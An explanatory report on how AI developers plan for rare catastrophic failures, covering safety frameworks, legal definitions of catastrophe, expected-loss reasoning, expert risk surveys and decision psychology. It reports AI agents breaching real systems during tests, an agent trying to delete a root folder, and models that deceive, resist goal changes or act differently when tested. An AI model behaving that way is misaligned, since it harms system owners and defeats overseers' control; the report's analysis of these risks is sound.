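# How AI developers judge and plan for rare, catastrophic failures

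## What is a rare, high-severity failure, and why is it hard to plan for?

A rare, high-severity failure is one that is unlikely in any given year, or in any single use of a system, but would cause catastrophic harm. A nuclear reactor meltdown is a familiar example. For advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the feared failures include a model helping a small group build a biological weapon and a model escaping the control of the people who run it. No publicly known AI failure has caused harm on that scale, so developers have to plan for events they have never seen, and they disagree about how likely those events are.

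People in the field call these companies frontier developers because they train models at or near the highest capability of the time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are among the best known. Lawmakers identify them mainly by the computing power used in training. California's threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations, with heavier duties for developers whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, according to the text of Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the European Union presumes a model carries "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations. Few companies meet either threshold. The drafters of the EU's safety rules for such models wrote on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed about 5 to 15 providers.

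### The kinds of failure

In misuse, a person with bad intent uses a model for skills they lack. Developers worry most about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and about large cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI prioritizes biological tests among CBRN tests because a biological attack could do the most harm. It also notes that someone trying to build a nuclear bomb still needs fissile material, which no model can provide.

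Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the EU's guide to complying with its AI Act, lists possible sources of this danger, including misalignment (the model pursues ends its makers did not intend), deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

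Autonomous agents can cause accidents without a malicious person or an elaborate plan. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Anthropic then found that its own models had also breached real-world systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Such accidents can be hard to distinguish from loss of control. OpenAI counts autonomous conduct as loss of control if it would be murder, assault, extortion or theft when done by a human.

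The EU Code has a fourth category, harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. California's definition of catastrophic risk has no such category, and OpenAI calls its own approach to manipulation "exploratory".

### What a frontier safety framework is

Most frontier developers have published a frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards they then require. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. Twelve companies had one by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

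In a typical framework, the developer reasons backwards from the disaster. It first writes down a threat model, a plausible path from the AI model to catastrophic harm. It then works out what the AI model would need to be able to do to make that path possible, and sets that ability as a capability threshold. Staff test each new model against the threshold. If the model reaches it, the developer must add protection against theft of the model and misuse by its users. If the protection isn't ready, the developer is supposed to hold back the release or, under some policies, stop training.

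Under OpenAI's policy on biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the "High" threshold when it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" when it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the full engineering cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. The policy requires safeguards before release for a "High" model and during development for a "Critical" one.

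METR found that all twelve policies include safeguards on deployment, nine include capability thresholds, and eight include conditions for halting development. Developers have since replaced some of these policies. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its main policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

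These policies began as voluntary promises, but California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, though each still sets its own thresholds. The governor signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In Europe, developers that sign the Code commit to proceeding with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code's safety chapter a minimum standard that goes far beyond current industry practice.

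A capability threshold is only a proxy for risk because it describes what a model can do. The chance of a disaster also depends on how many people would try to cause one, how well the safeguards work, and what other obstacles those people would face.

### Where laws and companies draw the line

The definition of a catastrophe varies from document to document. OpenAI alone has published three definitions, in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023), *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), the last of which it wrote to meet its legal duties. The table compares them with the definitions in the EU Code, SB 53 and an earlier version of SB 53 described in a California Assembly analysis.

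| Document | Harm to people | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, earlier version (California Assembly) | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | Over $1 billion |
| SB 53, as enacted (AGORA) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured in a single incident | Over $1 billion |
| EU Code (Samwald and colleagues) | No figure | No figure |
| Preparedness Framework, 2023 (OpenAI) | Severe harm to or death of "many individuals" | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
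| Preparedness Framework, 2025 (OpenAI) | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 (OpenAI) | More than 50 deaths in a single incident | $1 billion |

An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people would be a catastrophe under California's definition but would fall far below what the *Preparedness Framework* calls "severe harm". OpenAI set that bar high on purpose so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it says its safeguards also address many lesser harms. Because the definitions differ so widely, a probability of "catastrophe" means little unless the reader knows which one it uses. An event that killed thousands would generally meet California's definition too, so anyone estimating both probabilities should make California's at least as high.

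The Californian definition has low numerical thresholds, but other conditions narrow it. The harm must arise from one incident, so deaths from separate incidents cannot be added together to reach the threshold. The model must also have given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, unless the other source is also an AI model of this general kind. A developer therefore cannot cite a rival's chatbot as proof that the information was already public.

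The EU's AI Act instead defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through negative effects on health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole. Samwald and colleagues add features that help identify such a risk. It may materialise faster than anyone can respond, set off further risks, or be hard or impossible to reverse. A definition like this can include a rigged election in which nobody dies, and it leaves more to the developer's judgement than a death count does.

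### Probability, severity and expected loss

Safety engineers treat risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. They state the probability over a period or number of uses, and the unit matters because a failure with odds of one in a million per use will happen about a thousand times in a billion uses. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) take this definition of risk from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety standard. They contrast it with the more general ISO 31000, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives and so includes opportunities. The ISO 31000 definition also covers a late product launch, which is one reason they prefer the narrower definition where lives are at stake.

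Multiplying the two quantities gives the expected loss, the average harm per year over a very long run. Suppose a technology has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing a million people:

Expected loss = 1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 100 deaths a year

Suppose a disaster that would kill one million people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, independent of other years. Its expected loss is 100 deaths a year, the same as for a machine that kills exactly 100 people every year. After a decade, the machine has killed 1,000 people, and investigators can learn from those deaths. The probability that the disaster has not happened in that time is (1 − 1/10,000)^10, or about 99.9%, so investigators will almost certainly have no deaths to study, and anyone who called the hazard harmless will seem to have been right. It would take about 6,900 years to reach even odds of seeing the disaster at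 least once.

These two hazards have the same expected loss, but there are good reasons to treat them differently. A society can absorb 100 deaths a year, whereas a million at once might break the institutions that would have to respond. The damage could also be more than any industry could pay for, as Kierans and colleagues point out about nuclear power and AI. They note that the United States caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the insurance available to it, though the cap doesn't limit the harm itself.

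An organisation's risk tolerance is the greatest risk it will accept, ideally stated as both a probability and a severity, such as no more than a 1-in-10,000 chance a year of a million deaths. A near miss is an event that could have caused severe harm but did not, because of chance or a late safeguard. Near misses are useful because they happen more often than disasters and reveal the same weaknesses. The EU Code requires signatories to consider them when identifying risks.

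All of this is easiest when the odds are known, as they are for a car insurer with millions of crashes to count. AI catastrophes have no such record, so two well-informed people can look at the same evidence and give odds that differ a hundredfold without either making an arithmetic mistake. Ten years without a disaster would do little to settle their disagreement. Suppose one puts the yearly chance of the million-death disaster at 1 in 10,000, the other puts it at 1 in 100, and a third person thinks each is equally likely to be right. Even the higher estimate implies a 90% chance of getting through ten years without the disaster, so after ten such years the third person's confidence in that estimate should fall only from 50% to about 47.5%. The expected loss, averaged over both estimates, drops from 5,050 deaths a year to about 4,800, and nearly all of that loss still comes from the higher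 estimate.

The EU Code (Samwald et al.) requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but allows them to express these estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical". It invokes the precautionary principle where the data do not yet allow a complete assessment.

### Why AI is harder than aviation or nuclear power

Aviation and nuclear power also face rare disasters, and both have become much safer, partly because they have had more time. Over a long history that included accidents, aviation developed strict software standards, which require documentation throughout a program's life and let regulators audit it. Frontier AI safety frameworks have existed only since 2023. Kierans and colleagues consider nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI, but they concede that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear by comparison.

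Even a long record would help less in AI than it does in aviation, because AI models change so quickly. An airline may fly the same type of aircraft for decades, but a frontier developer replaces its best model within months, and the new one can do things the old one could not. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, gives this as the reason why a safety case is hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under the EU Code, a developer may treat a new model as similarly safe to an assessed one only if, among other conditions, the new model scores essentially no higher on the relevant benchmarks. A model that advances the frontier will usually fail that condition, so its developer cannot rely on the previous model's clean record.

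The harm may also be new. OpenAI's "Critical" thresholds are for threats with "no ready precedent", so there are, almost by definition, no past cases to count. Harm can occur even before a model is released. An airliner carries no passengers until regulators have certified the design, whereas the breach at Hugging Face happened during testing. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited that breach as a sign of the growing risks from increasingly capable systems. In November 2026 it went further in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), setting out a policy of training frontier models with no live internet access because it cannot yet fully rely on their alignment to prevent harm.

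Rare AI failures are also hard to plan for because some people deliberately try to cause them. A person trying to get weapons advice from a model will try one phrasing after another until something works, whereas metal fatigue involves no such search for weaknesses. Airlines and reactor operators face saboteurs too, so the difference is partly one of degree. A popular model has a vast number of users, and an attacker needs only an account.

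Planning is harder when the AI system itself causes the harm. Engineers can test a model in a dangerous situation thousands of times, which they could not do with an airliner. OpenAI, for example, has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the company's own containment. But a model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the two, whereas a wing bends on a test rig much as it would in the air. A clean result from such a model is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, and there are also statistical limits on what any number of clean tests can prove. California's SB 53 allows for this possibility. It requires developers to report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt.

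## How likely do AI developers and their staff think a catastrophe is?

In the latest large survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently strip it of power. Staff at frontier developers are harder to poll. Several have publicly given odds of 10% or more, but they volunteered to speak, and none of the surveys below randomly sampled their colleagues.

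### What AI researchers answer

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026) reports the latest round of the longest-running survey, which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run since 2016. The survey polls researchers who publish at leading AI venues, and they answered this round in December 2024. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and about 10% of the recipients replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey. After AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained.

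AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 2023 round.

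Most respondents to the AI Impacts survey probably don't train frontier models. AI Impacts thinks its sample under-represents researchers at frontier companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it draws names from. This could bias the result in either direction. Staff at frontier companies see dangerous capabilities early, which could make them worry more, but people who worry a great deal may refuse to work there.

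The extinction question has no deadline, so a researcher could answer 10% while thinking of the year 2300. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked about the next five years. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale harm to something intangible such as democratic norms. The panel put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by late 2030 at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) if companies and governments carried on as they were. With efforts to reduce the risk, the estimate was 12%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (July 2026).

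A hundred billion dollars in damage is a much lower threshold than a million deaths. A single bad hurricane can cause that much damage, so an expert could give a high probability of catastrophe while expecting hardly anyone to die. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the same level on their severity scale may not be equally severe for different kinds of harm.

There is also a problem with taking the 24 estimates at face value. The panel gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, and gave all 24 more than 5% even with mitigation. Suppose the risks were independent, with a 10% chance for each of the 18 and 5% for each of the other six:

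Chance of at least one catastrophe in five years = 1 − 0.9^18 × 0.95^6 ≈ 89%

Adding these estimates up would overstate the total risk because the categories overlap. An AI-designed bioweapon, for instance, belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". I would also be wary of quoting any one estimate alone, because the experts had to consider 24 risks one at a time and may have given each too much weight.

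Researchers answer very differently when the question doesn't mention extinction. When more than 4,000 AI researchers were asked an open question, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, and the proportion was about the same in academia and industry. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%) came up more often, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. A larger share than the 3% worried about the control or alignment of future AI.

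The 3% and 10% figures are compatible, because a researcher can think extinction has a one-in-ten chance and still name misinformation, which is already happening, as the main concern. In AI Impacts' own survey, 83% saw AI-assisted false information as a substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. People can also fear a catastrophe while expecting AI to do good overall. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly or very good.

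### Why experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looks for the beliefs behind these differences. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), but weren't asked for a probability. The table gives the average ratings for four statements. "AGI" here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

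| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |

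Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate them. If the same people rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because someone who puts the risk at 1% may find that alarming and still think that people who quote 50% are exaggerating.

The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is large, but it is based on very few people's ratings. Every average in the safety column is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven safety researchers rated these statements. The industry averages similarly suggest about fourteen respondents. Most of the safety researchers had also been through the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the survey, so they may have learned the same arguments there.

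Field found that the answers clustered into two views, one of AI as a tool that people can control and the other of AI as an agent that they may be unable to control. He suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. For example, 63% of participants knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field's own experiment gives his explanation little support. Participants' views barely changed after they read a short passage,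 in most cases a warning about AI or technology, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test.

### What product developers worry about

Opinion surveys don't show what people do about a risk at work. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) spent about an hour interviewing each of 35 IBM developers who build products around AI agents. They wanted to know which risks the developers were aware of, what motivated them to act, and whether they were able to. Each developer ranked five risks and explained the ranking, then mapped the causes and consequences of one risk their team had tried to reduce, along with the safeguards against both.

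The developers mostly talked about risks directly tied to the product. Nineteen of the 35 raised inaccuracy, which gets worse when an agent builds on its own mistakes over many steps. Ten raised attacks on or damage to the tools and data an agent can reach, and eight raised agents breaking their rules. IBM's cybersecurity team had flagged one agent for trying to find and delete a root folder, the top-level directory containing everything else on a system.

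Developers were more willing to act on a risk when it threatened the agent's performance, customer adoption or a client's needs. They hesitated when a fix would delay the product, reduce its value or fall outside what they saw as their job. They gave lower priority to job displacement and users' privacy. Developers who did act often had to make the agent less useful, for example by restricting its tools or having a person approve its actions, and they had no reliable way to check whether these safeguards worked.

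The interviews weren't about mass deaths or loss of human control, so we can't infer from them how likely IBM's developers think a catastrophe is. Lee and colleagues also recruited only people who had already worked on reducing agent risks, so a typical product developer may pay less attention to those risks. The IBM teams are a poor guide to the views of a frontier developer's safety staff, some of whom work on catastrophic risk full time. They are probably a better guide to its product teams, who also have customers and deadlines. If those teams think the same way, they are unlikely to spend much time on a rare failure that no customer has complained about.

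### What frontier staff and executives say in public

In early September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a model. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed the stakes, whereas Anthropic understood them and was locked in a race anyway, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

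Evan Hubinger, who still worked on alignment at Anthropic, backed Coxon up. He estimated a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The newspaper changed this to "this decade" in the summary at the top of the article, which allows less than half as much time. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be about 1% a year. That yearly chance of extinction is roughly a hundred times the chance of the million-death disaster in the previous section's example.

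Other current and former insiders have gone further. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half (SMARTmania, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*). Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at no less than 10%, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

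Palisade's interviewees and Coxon know things about frontier models that most survey respondents don't, but their views are not reliable evidence of what their colleagues think. Palisade has released 12 of its 22 interviews. It found its interviewees through its own contacts, and it admits that safety teams are over-represented and that the people who agreed to take part were mainly those with something to say. Coxon's claim about "the people building AI" is his own account of conversations at two companies. His resignation is good evidence that he means it, since quitting is a bigger sacrifice than filling in a questionnaire, but he could still be wrong about the odds.

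Executives have also warned of catastrophe, often without giving odds. In June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and senior figures at Microsoft and Meta signed an open letter about AI-derived bioweapons. When Axios asks AI leaders in private which risk worries them most, almost all of them name a pathogen that spreads too quickly to stop. These warnings concern misuse by people, whereas Coxon and Christiano fear loss of control, so someone could consistently give a low estimate for one and a high estimate for the other. Some senior figures have dismissed the danger almost entirely. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put the chance of an existential catastrophe below 1% in a 2023 post cited by Field.

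### How far to trust the numbers

The biggest weakness of these surveys is that people choose whether to answer. When researchers put a nearly identical question to the audience of a public event at Harvard, the average answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to who attended. But the Harvard question also added the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges to choose from instead of a blank to fill in, and more than two years of AI progress separated the two surveys.

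AI Impacts has a milder version of the same problem, because nine in ten of the people it invited didn't reply. Of those who did, 51% gave at least 10%. Among everyone invited, the share could be anywhere from about 5%, if all the non-respondents would have answered below 10%, to about 95%, if they would all have answered 10% or more. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey data alone can't rule them out. In a forum discussion of the 2023 round, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one commenter suggested inviting 4,000 random researchers and paying them perhaps $100 each, which could cut the cost and get more of them to reply. Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate how robust her method is.

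Some researchers object to the survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round because he thought many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If other sceptics also declined, the estimates are too high.

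The wording of a question can greatly change the answers in these surveys. AI Impacts' respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave even odds by 2098. Their extinction estimates vary less with wording. In the latest round, the average across three versions of the question was 18.2%, almost the same as the 18.3% for the main version. In 2023, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the wording. Leaving extinction out of the question, as the open survey did, makes a very large difference, compared with a moderate one for rephrasing it.

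Concern probably didn't double, even though the median rose from 5% to 10%. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can move from one round number to the next when only a few people change their minds. Only 51% of the latest respondents gave 10% or more, and if that share had been two percentage points lower, the median would have been below 10%.

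Ten per cent also comes up often. It is the AI Impacts median and the low end of Hubinger's and Nanda's estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade did not seem unreasonable. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 models from 33 developers gave a median answer of 10.0% to AI Impacts' question. The paper concludes that the models are probably repeating their training data, which includes published expert polls. People read those polls too, and 10% is a natural number to give for a risk that seems serious but unlikely. Each person who gives it in public makes it easier for others to do the same.

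Free-form answers are especially poor at distinguishing small probabilities. For planning, a 1% chance implies a hundred times the expected loss of a 0.01% chance, but both will feel "very unlikely" to someone filling in a form. Averages also obscure the difference. The mean barely changes if the most sceptical twentieth of respondents answer one in a million instead of 1%, whereas one respondent in twenty answering 100% adds five percentage points to it.

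People may also have reasons to distort their answers. A developer's staff could exaggerate the danger because it makes the product sound powerful, and safety researchers could do so because it makes their work sound important. Coxon insisted that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". When Mary Phuong of DeepMind was asked in her Palisade interview about the theory that such warnings are marketing, she told viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

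There are also motives to understate the danger. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced a post in which Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express fear in private. Survey respondents can feel this pressure too. In the comments on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one researcher recalled feeling uneasy about giving his real estimate of 65% in a 2020 survey, because he expected reputable colleagues to say 10% and didn't want to seem weird. He gave it anyway, but others may have lowered theirs. Nobody knows whether more people understate their estimates than overstate them.

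### Do these estimates mean anything?

People in the field call a personal estimate of this kind a "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine it, and that some people mean extinction by "doom" while others include the collapse of civilisation. In the interview where he endorsed 10%, Hinton also said that nobody knows how to estimate the chance.

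Sceptics have a strong argument that a p(doom) may only express a feeling, however precise it looks, because it has no track record or agreed model behind it. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's 10% chance of rain by collecting a hundred such forecasts and seeing whether it rained on about ten of those days, but nobody can do this for human extinction. The researchers who collect the numbers partly agree. Saeri and colleagues describe theirs as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated real-world frequencies, and AI Impacts also warns that expert opinion may be inaccurate on such questions.

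The usual reply is that developers have to decide what to do anyway, and their decisions imply a probability whether or not they write one down. Suppose that delaying a release would cost $1 billion and would remove the risk of one particular catastrophe, which would do $1 trillion of damage. On expected loss, the delay is worthwhile if the chance of that catastrophe is above 1 in 1,000:

$1 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 1/1,000

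A developer that understands these stakes and releases the model immediately is acting as if the chance were lower than that, even if it says the probability is unknowable. Asking the developer for a number at least gives other people an estimate to dispute.

I think this reply is right, but it shows only that a developer can't avoid taking a position on the odds. It doesn't make anyone's estimate more accurate. A developer could also reject expected loss as its rule and refuse any risk of an irreversible disaster that it can't rule out, in which case it wouldn't need a precise probability. People who do use expected loss only need to know whether the probability is high enough to change their decision. In the example, a 2% chance and a 20% chance both justify the delay.

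Forecasters can at least build a track record on nearer-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific predictions about AI and measures their accuracy over time, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a 2026 wave that asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, as well as smaller AI harms and losses from cybercrime. Within a few years, the predictions about smaller events can show who forecasts well, but people who are good at predicting cybercrime losses may not be good at predicting such a catastrophe.

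## How does memory of past incidents change judgements of rare risks?

People who learn about a rare danger mainly from experience tend to act as though it were smaller than it is, because most of them have never seen it happen. A recent, shocking event can make them overreact. Psychologists have studied these errors with small gambles and hurricane scenarios, and researchers in finance and management have described similar patterns in banks, drug companies and the rocket industry. None of these studies tested AI developers, so how well the findings apply to them depends on how similar their situation is to the ones studied.

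### What quiet years should teach

Return to the person who was torn evenly between a 1% and a 0.01% yearly chance of disaster, and suppose that five years pass without one. If the higher estimate is right, the chance of five quiet years was 0.99^5, or about 95.1%. If the lower one is right, it was 0.9999^5, or about 99.95%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the confidence this person should still have in the higher estimate:

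0.951 ÷ (0.951 + 0.9995) ≈ 49%

Five quiet years should therefore lower this person's confidence in the higher estimate by about one percentage point. Lowering it to 10% would take roughly 220 quiet years. A disaster is much stronger evidence, and one in the first year should raise that confidence from 50% to 99%.

The person's estimate of the yearly risk, averaged over both possibilities, starts at 0.505%. It should fall to about 0.493% after the five quiet years, or roughly double to 0.99% after a disaster in the first year. Someone who starts from these beliefs overreacts if they stop worrying after five quiet years, or if they see one disaster and then expect another every few years, unless that disaster also revealed something new about its causes.

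This calculation assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year, which is unlikely when developers keep replacing their models. Better safeguards could also explain a period without incidents, but someone would have to check them to know that.

### Why experience misleads

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) asked 100 students in Haifa to choose between pairs of gambles. Half read the possible outcomes and their odds on a screen. The other half saw only two buttons, one for each gamble. Each click showed a sample outcome from that button's gamble, and the students could click as often as they liked before making a choice that counted.

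In one problem, the students chose between losing 3 points for sure and taking a 10% chance of losing 32, with each point worth two cents. The gamble was slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by clicking.

Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap. The clickers gave the rare outcome less weight whether it was good or bad, so clicking didn't simply make them bolder. When the choice was between a 10% chance of winning 32 points and a sure 3 points, only 20% of the clickers took the gamble, compared with 48% of the readers.

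Much of the explanation is statistical. The chance of missing a 10% event in seven draws is:

0.9^7 ≈ 48%

In the problem with the rare prize, the median student drew seven times from the gamble, and 18 of the 25 students (72%) never saw the prize. That is higher than the 48% chance of missing it in seven draws, partly because students who stopped earlier were more likely to miss it. What students saw strongly affected their choices. In the problem with the rare loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than its odds implied took the gamble, while only six of the other 13 did.

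Real disasters are much rarer than 10%, so experience misleads more people. Someone who works for 40 years beside a hazard with a 1% yearly chance of disaster has a 67% chance of never seeing one.

The gap has held up in later research. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined data on more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people and found an average gap of 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure. When people could decide when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome in about 36% of trials.

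The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a risky option and a safe one, and it grew as the outcome became rarer. But it nearly vanished on one of the two measures when both options were risky. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, waiting can also be risky, even if it seems safe, because a less careful rival may release first. If the developer sees both options as risky, these results give less reason to expect a large gap.

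Some researchers doubt that the gap shows any psychological bias, because people who never see the rare event may be reasoning well from a bad sample. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) attributes this objection to Fox and Hadar and argues that the underweighting goes beyond sampling error. The meta-analysis by Wulff and colleagues supports that argument. When they looked only at trials in which people had seen outcomes at close to their true frequency, a gap still appeared in five of the six problems with enough data to check. But they concluded that small samples were the largest cause of the gap.

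Another possible cause is recency, the tendency to give recent events more weight. A rare event is unlikely to be among the last few events a person saw, so recency would shrink its influence even in a large sample. Hertwig and colleagues found that the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of choices, compared with 59% for the first half. But of 21 studies that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, ten found a recency effect, nine found none, and two found that early draws mattered more.

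### Does it help to know the odds?

Frontier developers learn about catastrophe from descriptions as well as from experience. They write threat models, read expert surveys and publish safety frameworks, all of which describe events that nobody has seen. This should make them somewhat less likely to underestimate rare risks, since people who read the odds in these experiments tended to give rare events more weight.

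The protection may not last. In experiments where people know the odds, choose repeatedly and see the result each time, they tend at first to accept a sure loss of 1 rather than a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, but they come to favour the gamble in fewer than five rounds. A developer's staff could similarly read a frightening threat model in their first week, then become less cautious as one launch after another goes smoothly.

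*Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2015) offers some evidence on the other side, from an online experiment in which people decided over several periods whether to insure against a hurricane. Participants knew the probability and size of the loss, and knew that neither would change. Of these participants, 63% behaved consistently with expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk. This is encouraging for cases where the odds are known, but no one can tell an AI developer the true probability of a catastrophe or promise that it will be the same next year.

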